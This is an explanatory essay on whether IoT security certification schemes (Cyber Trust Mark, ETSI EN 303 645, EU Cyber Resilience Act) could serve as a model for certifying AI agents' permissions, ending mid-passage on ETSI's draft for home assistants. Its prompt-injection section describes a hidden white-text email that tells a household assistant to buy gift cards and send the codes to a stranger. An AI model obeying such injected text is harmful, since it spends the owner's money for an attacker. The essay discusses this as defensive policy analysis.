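# Connected-device security certification as a model for AI agent permissions

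## Device security certification and agent permissions

Device security certification means checking an internet-connected product, such as a camera, a router or a smart lock, against published security requirements and showing buyers or regulators the result. Most of today's schemes date from after 2016, when criminals took over hundreds of thousands of household devices and used them to knock major websites offline. The best known are the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label in the United States; ETSI EN 303 645, a European technical standard; and the Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union law that sets security requirements for hardware and software.

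AI agents raise a related problem, because buyers have little way of seeing everything an agent is permitted to do. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, usually by calling tools, which are functions or services such as reading email, running code or making a payment. The harm an agent can do depends largely on its permissions, the grants that let it use a given tool, account, data source or network destination, possibly with limits. Makers, online services and owners each set some of these permissions. Governments already run certification programs to tell buyers whether a camera is safe to connect. Whether the same programs could certify which networks and tools an agent may use depends on how agents get their access and on what device certification actually tests.

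The example throughout is a household assistant that reads its owner's email, browses the web and can pay by card. Its owner uses it to find bills, compare prices and reorder groceries.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. It can't send email, use a network or make a payment unless other software, called the host, acts on what it writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence: the host shows the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, and the host executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step.

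Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The host passes that request to the model along with a description of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. The model writes a short structured text that names the email-search tool and a search term. The host runs the search, using a credential the host holds, and adds the messages it finds to the model's input. The input now contains the bill, so the model proposes a call to the payment tool with a payee and an amount. The host makes the payment and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the owner.

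Ordinary software can refuse a tool call after the model proposes it and before it is executed. Surapani and colleagues consider this the natural place for security checks, and they want a check at every call instead of one broad grant at the start. The checks would cover calls that read data as well as calls that write it, since both reach systems outside the model. A limit enforced at this point can also be absolute. If the host's code rejects every card payment above €100, the model cannot make a larger one through the payment tool, whatever it writes. Such a limit is part of the permission ceiling, which is the most an agent may ever do, as enforced by ordinary software outside the language model.

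### Where permissions come from

The assistant usually gets access to the owner's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a person's behalf at another without learning the password. The email provider shows the owner a page listing the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading or sending messages. If the owner agrees, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that the host presents with each request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this consent flow the main mechanism for consumer agents that connect to email, social media or financial data. The permissions on the consent page, known as scopes, typically describe a kind of access rather than a task, so an owner who lets the assistant read mail to find one electricity bill has normally let it read all the mail. Surapani and colleagues distinguish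 authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that particular request is allowed. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still attempt an action that should not be allowed.

Agents also gain abilities by connecting to tools that other people run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol for finding and calling such tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP's first design had no authentication. Its developers later settled on OAuth, but in October 2025 South found that there was still no full standard for how an MCP server proves its authority to the further service it contacts for the agent. South also criticises a feature that let any client register itself with a server, because it leaves servers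 facing large numbers of anonymous clients. This is a problem for certification because a shop or bank can't check whether an agent is certified if it can't identify the product calling it.

The computer that runs the agent can also limit what it does. A sandbox restricts a program to the files and resources that the operator has put there. A firewall or proxy can block network traffic to any destination that isn't on an approved list. Neither control depends on the model's judgement, but both suit some tools much better than others. The assistant's payment tool may need to reach only one payment processor, while a browser limited to twenty sites would be much less useful.

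A host can also pause and ask for approval. For the household assistant, it might show the payee and the amount, then wait for the owner to press a button. These prompts work best when they are rare. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that people will approve them by reflex.

South points out that an agent bypasses the authorisation controls built for programming interfaces when it clicks through web pages as a person would. If the owner has left a webmail session open in the assistant's browser, the assistant can send mail from it, even if the owner never agreed to a scope for sending mail.

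### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text placed in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. This is possible because the user's request and the contents of an email both reach the model as text, with no dependable barrier between them. For example, a stranger might email the user a fake delivery notice with instructions, in white text on a white background, to buy gift cards and email the codes to a certain address.

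Surapani and colleagues observe that an email inbox is both something an agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. They therefore class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. It is a version of what security engineers call the confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a stranger with no access to a user's card can email instructions to an assistant that does have access.

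Every permission in this story works as the owner granted it. The email token and the card are valid, and the shop is real. A certificate listing the assistant's three abilities would have been accurate the whole time. The damage comes from the combination, and Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effects of permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

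### The vocabulary of certification

A standard is a document that sets out requirements. A baseline is the minimum set of security requirements a product must meet to earn a certificate or label, so a product that passes may be only adequate. For example, the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, set up the Cyber Trust Mark in its order *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) to assure buyers that a product meets minimum standards.

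Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product meets its requirements. Sometimes the maker's own declaration is enough, and sometimes an outside body has to agree. In EU law, the outside bodies that a member state has designated for this work are called notified bodies. Outside bodies must themselves be assessed, a step known as accreditation. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), the companies that will decide on applications for the American label cannot approve any until they are accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products.

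A label shows buyers the result. The Cyber Trust Mark, for instance, pairs a logo with a QR code that links to a public registry entry. In market surveillance, authorities or certifiers check products already on the market and can demand fixes or withdrawal.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets out what manufacturers must achieve but leaves much of the technical detail to standards, according to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard, called a harmonised standard, gets what ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, describes as a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities start by assuming that the product complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. ETSI released 17 final drafts for this purpose on 13 August 2026, covering products such as operating systems, routers and firewalls,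 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. An equivalent for agents would need both a legal duty and a technical document precise enough to test against.

### From Mirai to the Cyber Resilience Act

Mirai, malware that surfaced in August 2016, strongly influenced the device schemes. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reconstructs how it spread. An infected device scanned the internet for others that accepted remote logins, then tried ten random username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. When a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak, including cameras, video recorders, routers and printers.

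Its operators used this botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to flood chosen targets with traffic. In October 2016, an attack on the internet company Dyn took down more than 80 websites, including Twitter, Amazon and Netflix, according to an account cited in the FCC's order. Antonakakis and colleagues attributed the success of this crude technique partly to the widespread use of insecure default passwords. They also found that the design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices were hijacked. The second finding made regulation look practical, because a rule that changed how a few companies designed their devices could protect many homes.

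The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) gave manufacturers of connected devices (the "Internet of Things", or IoT) thirteen voluntary guidelines. The first three were to avoid default passwords, provide a public contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and keep software updated. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018), a blog post on the code, acknowledges that none of this was new to engineers and blames default passwords and open ports for "stuff like Mirai".

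ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (EN 303 645) followed in June 2020 as a European baseline for the same class of products. It is generic enough to cover both a smart watch and a washing machine, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Singapore launched its labelling scheme that October. The US government announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the FCC adopted the framework in March 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to Willkie's *European Commission issues guidance to help businesses comply with the CRA* (2026). It turned what had mostly been advice into binding duties for manufacturers.

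| Scheme | Voluntary or mandatory | Who assesses | What the buyer sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 (Europe) | Voluntary standard | The maker, or an assessor if a label scheme uses the standard | Nothing from the standard itself | Current edition dates from September 2024 |
| Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (Singapore) | Voluntary for most products | The maker declares at lower levels; laboratories test at higher ones | A label showing one of four levels | Launched October 2020 |
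| Cyber Trust Mark (US) | Voluntary | A recognised laboratory tests; a label administrator approves | A logo and a QR code | No labels yet; public comment under way |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Mandatory | The maker for most products; a notified body for some higher-risk ones | The CE marking | Reporting duties apply; full application on 11 December 2027 |

The American scheme has taken the longest to reach shops. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, listed the security controls, test methods and public registry among the matters still unsettled at the end of October 2026. In November the FCC was asking for comment on basic points such as the label's design, according to Geller (2026) in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*. The commissioner in charge, Olivia Trusty, hopes for labelled products within a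 year, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*. The EU is phasing in its law on the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and member states should have enough assessment bodies by 11 December. A scheme for agents based on either model would probably take years to go from the decision to the first certificate.

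### Why device rules look like a template

The FCC found that people shopping for connected devices worry about security but have no convenient way to judge it before buying, partly because the information is often in a manual inside the sealed box. The owner of a household AI assistant has a similar problem, because the chat window does not show which servers the assistant contacts, how much access its email token grants, or what happens when a hostile message arrives.

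Failures also harm people other than the owner. Mirai's intended targets were Dyn and everyone who wanted to use the sites that depended on it, not the people whose cameras it used. An assistant that obeys an injected instruction could likewise send fraudulent messages to everyone in its owner's address book. A label helps a buyer who wants a safer product, but it does much less to prevent harm to strangers, since the buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect them. Harm to strangers is therefore a better argument for compulsory rules than harm to buyers. The FCC nevertheless rejected a mandate. It accepted that a voluntary programme might limit adoption in the near term, but expected faster results and willing cooperation from industry, with consumer demand spreading the label over time.

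Connected devices and agents are less alike in how they fail. A default password is a fixed property of a product, so an inspector who finds it in one unit knows that every other unit has it. An agent's failures depend on what it reads, including emails that no laboratory will have tested, and on permissions that its owner may have added long after buying it.

Some of an agent's weaknesses, however, are similar to a default password. Suppose the household assistant arrives with full access to the mailbox and no limit on card payments, and the owner has to find the settings page to change either. The manufacturer chose these defaults once for every customer, and most customers will never change them. An inspector could find them in an afternoon without predicting what the model will write.

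## Which products and companies a certificate covers

To check an assistant's default settings, an inspector first has to know which parts belong to the assistant. The household assistant may consist of an app on its owner's phone, software on the maker's servers, a language model rented from a second company, and tools run by several others. A smart lock has a milder version of this problem because it also depends on an app and a server. Each device scheme has a rule for where the certified product ends.

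### The Cyber Trust Mark

The American label covers a physical IoT device and any other components a buyer needs to use it beyond its basic functions, such as a phone app, a gateway that links it to the internet, or the maker's servers. The FCC's 2024 order defines an IoT device as an internet-connected device that deliberately emits radio energy and has at least one sensor or actuator, meaning a part that measures the physical world or acts on it. A smart lock qualifies because it has a motor and a radio. The label also covers communication links to third-party components outside the manufacturer's control, but not the components themselves.

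ETSI EN 303 645 also starts from the device. It covers consumer devices and their interactions with online services, but not the services themselves.

An assistant that consists only of software therefore can't earn the American label. The same assistant inside a smart speaker could, because the speaker has a microphone and a radio, and the FCC has named voice-activated shopping devices as likely candidates. The label would cover the speaker, its app and the maker's own servers, but not the grocery shop's server or a language model that another company controls. This omission is serious for an agent because much of the harm it can do passes through such services.

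### Software and remote processing in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software as well as physical devices. It applies to a "product with digital elements", which is a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions", according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). The product must connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, and must be supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A phone app, a laptop's operating system and a smart fridge can all qualify.

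Remote data processing is the part of a product that runs somewhere else. The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's reading of it, gives three conditions that must all hold:

- the processing takes place at a distance;
- without it, the product could not perform one of its functions, however minor;
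- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or took responsibility for its development.

Who operates the servers makes no difference, so a manufacturer can't exclude its software from the product by running it on a rented cloud. The condition about design is narrow. In a March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), development under the manufacturer's responsibility means that a contractor builds the software solely for that manufacturer, which then owns it. A licensed service with many customers doesn't count, even if slightly modified.

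Pure online services fall outside the Act. According to the July guidance, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not, for that reason alone, a product with digital elements. The March draft was less clear because it described remote access, alongside downloading, as a way of supplying users with copies of a program. That could have supported an argument for covering agents that run entirely in the cloud. Under the July version, coverage depends on where the software runs, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Lewis Silkin expects national authorities to follow the guidance.

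### Installed agents and cloud agents

Suppose the household assistant is a program that its owner installs on a computer. The Act covers the program because it runs on that computer and uses a network. What else belongs to the product depends on who built the language model. If the assistant's maker also developed the model and runs it on a server, that processing meets all three conditions, because the assistant can do nothing without it. The Act's security requirements then also apply to that processing.

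If the maker rents another company's model, the condition about design isn't met. On the draft's reasoning, the maker should treat the model much like a bought-in component. It has to assess the risks, build safeguards into its own product and look into the supplier's security, but the supplier's servers don't become part of the product. Two assistants that use the same model and behave identically could therefore have conformity assessments with very different scopes.

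An assistant that the owner opens in a web browser, and that otherwise runs entirely on the maker's servers, is outside the Act, however much access it has. It could hold a mailbox token and a payment card and still be excluded, although the Act covers a commercial shopping-list app that synchronises over the internet. Other law still applies to the company. The Act's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), refers to a separate directive, NIS 2, for cloud providers of medium size and above. But NIS 2 concerns how organisations manage security risks and wouldn't by itself give an assistant a product certificate.

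Offering a phone app changes the result. An app that users download and install is a product with digital elements, and so is a browser extension, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If the app needs a service that its manufacturer developed, the Act covers that service too. So if a company offers one assistant through both a website and an app, the app would bring the company's servers into scope, and people who use only the website would benefit from the same security work.

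It is harder to tell how far the product extends into those servers. In the draft guidance's example of a banking app, the product includes the interface layer that communicates with the app but not the ledger that records transactions, because the app never contacts the ledger directly. The bank must still protect the app against a compromised ledger. An assistant's servers could be arranged similarly, with one program receiving the owner's request and another behind it holding the email token and making the payment. A strict reading of the banking example might leave the second program, which uses the permissions, outside the product. That would be an odd result, since this program does what the owner bought the assistant to do, and the draft also describes the boundary as the place where processing necessary for the product's functions happens. A scheme for agents would do better to state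 that the program that executes tool calls is part of the product.

### Tool servers that other people run

The owner now connects the assistant to a grocery shop's MCP server, which runs on the shop's computers. Because people reach it only remotely, the server isn't a product in its own right. It isn't part of the assistant either, since the assistant's maker didn't design it.

The draft guidance gives a close parallel, in which a bank builds another company's customer-support chat into its app. The chat is necessary for one of the app's functions, but the bank didn't develop it, so the bank should treat it like a third-party component. An attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank or deliver malicious content. The draft suggests isolating the chat from the core banking features, controlling the flow of data and validating content. A hostile MCP server poses much the same danger,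 and isolation and data controls would suit an assistant well. Validating content would be less reliable because of prompt injection.

The parallel does not extend to timing. The bank chose its chat supplier before it released the app, and the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) describe due diligence on components that a manufacturer integrates during design and development. An assistant's owner may connect a server that did not exist when the assistant was developed. The maker can't investigate such a server in advance, but it can foresee that owners will connect unfamiliar ones, and its risk assessment must account for reasonably foreseeable use. The most natural reading is that the maker must make the assistant reasonably safe to connect to an unknown server but need not vouch for the server.

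Some MCP servers are programs that people download and run themselves, and a company that sells one is the manufacturer of a product. A company that sells part of its own assistant separately is also a manufacturer. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, distinct modules that a manufacturer offers for separate purchase or subscription are standalone products. A payment module sold as an optional extra could therefore need its own assessment.

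The Act usually doesn't cover free, open-source servers. It applies to open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. Besides charging a price, Lewis Silkin lists making money through a platform and requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. The Act would therefore cover a free shopping tool whose users must provide personal data for advertising, but not a tool that a volunteer offers without asking for anything in return. A website doesn't become a distributor just by hosting the code. Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards", and they aren't allowed to put the CE marking on it.

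The Act does allow checks on tools that nobody sells. Under its recitals, the Commission could create voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. A tool's users, or a company that builds the tool into a product, could pay for the check. An assistant maker might use such a programme to have a popular free MCP server examined, though the programme would need criteria suited to agents.

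Applied to the household assistant and its tools, the American and EU rules give the following results.

| Product | Cyber Trust Mark | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into a smart speaker | Eligible, with the maker's app and servers | Covered, with the maker's app and servers |
| Assistant installed on a computer | Not eligible | Covered |
| Cloud assistant that people use only in a browser | Not eligible | Outside |
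| Cloud assistant with an installed phone app | Not eligible | App covered, with the maker's remote processing that it needs |
| Another company's online MCP server | Not eligible | Outside, but a maker that builds it in must manage the risk |
| MCP server sold as a program to install | Not eligible | Covered |
| Volunteer's free, open-source MCP server | Not eligible | Outside |

### Important and critical products

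The Act also sorts products into classes, and higher classes generally require a stricter conformity assessment. Most products are in the default class. Annex III lists "important" products in two classes. Class I includes operating systems, browsers and password managers, and class II includes firewalls. Annex IV lists a few "critical" products, such as smartcards. The entry closest to an agent is "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", in class I of Annex III.

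A product's class is determined by its core functionality, meaning the main features it needs to fulfil its intended purpose. Extra functions don't affect the class, and neither does an important component inside a larger product. The example from cyberresilienceact.eu is a smartphone, which contains an operating system but isn't one. By the same logic, the household assistant doesn't become a browser just because it can open web pages. A browser with a built-in agent probably remains a browser, and so stays in class I.

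It is debatable whether the household assistant counts as a smart home virtual assistant. The Commission's technical description of the category broadly covers products that take requests in natural language and respond by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices in the home. That easily includes a smart speaker that orders groceries, but it doesn't include a program that reconciles a company's invoices. The household assistant runs errands for a home but controls no devices in it. The case for class I would be much stronger if its maker let it unlock the front door. Marketing could matter too, since Orrick lists promotional materials among the evidence for a product's core functionality.

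These classes are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent's permissions are. A coding agent that can delete a company's databases matches no entry in the annexes and would probably fall into the default class. A voice assistant that can only switch lamps on and off would count as an important product. A scheme for agents could instead base the class on the most harmful action the permission ceiling allows.

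### Overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define "agent" but concludes that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system.

The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act, links that Act to the AI Act. It covers products under the Cyber Resilience Act that are also high-risk AI systems. If such a product and its manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the law treats the product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally serves for both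 laws. But certain important and critical products, whose makers could otherwise assess themselves under the AI Act, must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for security, under the paragraph that Cyberday's *Article 12.1* reproduces.

Article 12 does not apply to an ordinary household assistant, because finding bills and reordering groceries are not high-risk uses. If the owner uses the assistant only through a browser, neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems covers it. Data protection law and the AI Act's transparency rules may still apply, but neither replaces a security baseline for the assistant's tools.

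Nannini and colleagues map nine categories of agent to the EU laws their actions trigger. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds has data protection duties as well as transparency duties under the AI Act. It becomes high-risk if it also takes part in certain credit or insurance decisions. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk from the start. Most of these agents share the same basic design, so their duties depend mainly on the field in which they work, the external actions they take and whose rights those actions affect.

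Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that a provider's first task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A permission certificate would need a similar list, so the provider could reuse much of the work. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. In April 2026 they found no agent-specific guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the two laws interact.

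### Who counts as the manufacturer

The assistant's maker, its owner and the online services it uses each set part of its access. The model's developer may add to that access by supplying its own tools, such as web search.

The Cyber Resilience Act nevertheless puts the main responsibility on one company. According to Addleshaw Goddard, anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they bought or adapted the components. For the household assistant, that is the company whose name is on the app. This makes sense for permissions because the same company usually writes the host, which can enforce a €100 payment limit with any model.

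The company may know much less about its suppliers than it needs to. The Commission's draft suggests that manufacturers write security guarantees into contracts with cloud suppliers, and lets them rely on evidence such as conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. A start-up has little power to negotiate with a large model developer, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't show how often a model follows instructions hidden in an email. The start-up would have to test that itself, and retest it whenever the developer changes the model.

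The AI Act divides responsibility differently. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the agent, and their providers have different duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk agent also has its own duties. This clarifies the role of the model's developer more than that of tool providers. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the companies that supply its tools. It exempts suppliers who release their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence.

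Owners mostly fall outside both sets of product duties. Someone who adds a grocery server to an assistant at home is not placing a new product on the market. A business that adds tools to an existing assistant and resells it may be doing so, especially if it uses its own name.

A permission certificate could follow the Cyber Resilience Act and name the assistant's maker as the responsible company. It could then cover only what that company controls: the tools that come with the assistant, their default permissions and the maximum permissions for anything the owner adds later. For example, it could certify that no added tool can spend more than €100, but not that the grocery server will deliver the right food or keep the shopping list private.

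### Whether the Act already reaches too far

Some critics think these rules already cover too much and would oppose extending them to agents. Anthony Rutkowski, a long-standing commentator on network security, argues in CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* that the Act's mandates are unworkable, its jurisdiction is sprawling and its assumptions are outdated. He wants a simpler successor that relies on existing standards and uses AI. An earlier CircleID article (2023) objected to the draft law's claim over code and manufacturers worldwide, and compared it to Common Criteria, an older security certification system that the article considers a failure.

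The complaint about jurisdiction is the weaker one. The Act applies to foreign companies because they supply products in the EU, and the EU regulates foreign toys and machinery on the same basis. Covering minor products also makes sense for security because, as the recitals note, attackers can use a less critical product to get into a network and then move to other systems. In the Mirai attacks, ordinary cameras and routers had already done a lot of damage together. The Act is also narrower than its critics suggest, because it excludes pure online services and non-commercial open-source software.

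The complaint about complexity is more convincing. The July guidance contains 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, but many answers still depend on the details of the individual product. A small company that builds an assistant from a rented model and a dozen outside tools would have to work out the boundary of each one. Larger companies can spread the cost of that work over many more customers.

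The Act's coverage of agents, however, is more uneven than excessive. It covers an installed assistant that can only read a calendar but not a browser-based one that can empty a bank account. Extending the Act to every online service would also cover a huge number of websites that have nothing to do with agents. A narrower rule could cover any commercial service that uses a language model to act on a user's accounts, wherever the software runs.

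Buyers and online services can set their own requirements without such a rule. On the matters it regulates, the Act prevents EU countries from adding their own cybersecurity conditions to the sale of covered products, but it lets any public or private body set stricter requirements for the products it buys or uses. A hospital could therefore refuse to buy any assistant that lacks a permission certificate, even though its government could not make that certificate a general condition of sale.

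## The security requirements and what they would ask of an agent

A hospital that buys only certified assistants needs to know what the certificate requires. The device schemes supply three lists of requirements. EN 303 645 has thirteen headings, the Cyber Trust Mark is based on ten criteria from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I contains fourteen product requirements. Most of these requirements suit an agent reasonably well, but they concentrate on keeping outsiders out of a product, and an agent can do serious harm without an intrusion.

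### What the three lists contain

ETSI designed EN 303 645 to protect against "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses", such as easily guessed passwords. The standard does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated attacks. Seven of its headings concern the device and its software: no universal default passwords, a way to manage vulnerability reports, software updates, safe storage of keys and similar secrets, secure communication, small attack surfaces, and software integrity. The other six cover the security of personal data, resilience to outages, examination of telemetry (the data a device sends back about its own operation), easy deletion of user data, easy installation and maintenance, and validation of input. Some provisions are mandatory and others are recommendations. ETSI expects to make more of the recommendations mandatory as products improve.

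NISTIR 8425 (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2022) sets out NIST's criteria as outcomes for the whole product, not just the device. Six outcomes describe what the product can do: identify itself and its components, let authorised people change its settings, protect data, restrict access to its interfaces, update its software, and help detect security incidents. The other four describe what the manufacturer does: keep documentation, receive questions and vulnerability reports, send out security information, and teach customers to use the product securely.

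Annex I opens with a general duty to provide a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Thirteen narrower requirements follow:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale;
- a secure default configuration;
- security updates;
- protection from unauthorised access;
- confidentiality of data;
- integrity of data, programs and settings;
- data minimisation;
- availability of essential functions;
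- limited harm to other devices and networks;
- a limited attack surface;
- measures that reduce the impact of an incident;
- records of relevant internal activity;
- secure deletion of data and settings.

The manufacturer's own risk assessment determines which of the thirteen requirements apply to a product. Part II of the annex covers vulnerabilities discovered later.

All three lists call for restricted access, protection of stored and transmitted data, and software updates, but some are more specific than others. An inspector can check for a universal default password, but checking for an "appropriate level of cybersecurity" requires a more detailed standard.

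### Counterparts for an agent

The table pairs the main device requirements with what each might mean for the household assistant.

| Device requirement | Main source | Counterpart for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No universal default password | EN 303 645 | A separate credential for each owner's agent | Well, though the credential does not limit what the agent does |
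| Secure default configuration | NIST, Annex I | No payments and narrow mailbox access until the owner allows more | Well |
| Safe storage of secrets | EN 303 645 | The host keeps tokens and card details out of the model's input | Well |
| Secure communication | All three | Encrypted links to the model and to tools | Well, but a hostile email arrives over an encrypted link too |
| Small attack surface | EN 303 645, Annex I | Few tools, each with narrow rights | Partly, because the riskiest tools are often the most useful |
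| Updates and software integrity | All three | Signed updates to the host, and notice of changes to the model or tools | Partly, because other companies change their tools when they like |
| Data minimisation | Annex I | Retrieval of only the messages a task needs | Partly, because email permissions are usually broader |
| Resilience to outages | EN 303 645, Annex I | A safe way to stop and resume a half-finished task | Partly, because restarting can repeat an action |
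| Records of activity | NIST, Annex I | A log of every tool call, including permitted ones | Well |
| Easy deletion | EN 303 645, Annex I | Deletion of the agent's memory and cancellation of its tokens | Partly, because other services keep their own copies |
| Validation of input | EN 303 645 | Checks on emails and web pages before the model reads them | Poorly for text, well for tool calls |
| Limited harm to other networks | Annex I | Limits on messages, requests and purchases | Poorly, because the duty covers only the availability of services |

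The credential requirement carries over closely to agents because sharing credentials has the same effect in both cases. Mirai could take over so many cameras because they shared a few passwords. Similarly, if a start-up gave every copy of its assistant the same key to a grocery service, anyone who extracted the key from one copy could place orders as any customer. Separate credentials limit a theft to one household and let the grocery service block one misbehaving assistant without cutting off the rest. They don't stop an assistant from using its own valid credential to buy the wrong thing.

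A small attack surface is harder to achieve. A camera maker can close an unused port without affecting the owner, and the assistant's maker can likewise remove a code-running tool that no household needs. But the maker can't remove access to the mailbox, the easiest way for a stranger to put text in front of the model, because the owner bought the assistant to read mail. The maker can still narrow the assistant's rights, for example by separating permission to read mail from permission to send it.

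Outages also need different treatment. A camera that loses power should start recording again when the power returns. But suppose the assistant sends a payment and loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. It has no confirmation that the payment went through, and if it tries again, the electricity company may receive the money twice. Payment systems prevent this by attaching a unique number to each request and refusing duplicates. A baseline for agents would have to require something similar for any action that could do harm if repeated.

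Deletion can also mislead an owner. Erasing the assistant's stored conversations does not cancel the token that gives it access to the mailbox, because the email provider issued that token. The maker would have to ask the provider to revoke it, and the owner should be able to see that this has happened.

### Access to a product and access by a product

These device requirements mostly control who may access the product, while an agent's permissions control what the agent may access and do. For a camera, controlling who gets in also limits what it can be used to do. The criminals behind Mirai had to get into a camera before they could use it against Dyn, so a better password would have protected both the camera's owner and Dyn.

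The connection is much weaker for an agent. In the gift-card attack described earlier, the stranger never logs in to the assistant, so an assistant could meet every requirement on passwords and authentication and still send the codes.

Device security also involves limiting outward access. The attack on Dyn consisted of outward traffic, and a router that let each camera contact only its manufacturer's servers would have stopped much of it. Manufacturers can declare in advance which destinations a device needs. The baselines put more weight on controlling access to the device because a camera has only a few legitimate sources of commands. An agent, by contrast, takes in text from almost anyone.

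Several existing requirements limit what a product may reach. ETSI recommends in EN 303 645 that software run with "least necessary privileges", taking both security and functionality into account. On a camera, for example, the program that streams video should not also be able to replace the operating system. The assistant's maker could follow the same advice by running the browser and the payment tool as separate programs, so that a fault in the browser does not expose the card. However, the recommendation concerns privileges on the device, and the assistant's most important privileges are at the email provider and the bank.

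Under NIST's criterion on interfaces, each component should use only the interfaces the product needs, and the product should prevent unauthorised transmissions to other components. This is closer to a rule about tools, but NIST wrote it for the parts of one product, and the assistant's tools mostly belong to other companies.

The Annex I duty on data minimisation allows a product to process only data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what its intended purpose requires. An assistant that copies a whole mailbox to the maker's servers to find one electricity bill would have trouble meeting that test. Because the duty covers reading data, it could restrict an agent before any harmful action takes place.

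Annex I also requires manufacturers to minimise a product's negative effects on the "availability of services" that other devices or networks provide. This requirement addresses attacks like Mirai, in which hijacked devices flooded websites with traffic. It would also cover an assistant that got stuck in a loop and sent a small shop's website thousands of requests a minute. It would not cover harm to money, privacy or reputation that leaves services available. For example, an assistant could send fraudulent messages to two hundred people in its owner's address book without straining the mail service.

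### ETSI's draft for home assistants

*Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (EN 304 631), one of the 17 drafts that ETSI released in August 2026, applies Annex I to something close to an agent. It covers the class I category of smart home virtual assistants, including software-only ones. Each requirement comes with assessment steps that end in a pass or a fail.

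The draft is very exact about who may use an assistant. It defines a class of functions "whose use can cause harm", which includes sending confidential data and affecting people's safety or privacy. The assistant must check a person's identity before carrying out most such functions, and the required strength of the check depends on the possible harm and on how the request arrives. For PINs and passwords, ETSI measures strength as the chance that an attacker guesses correctly within a set period:

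chance of a correct guess = length of the period × guesses allowed per second ÷ number of possible codes

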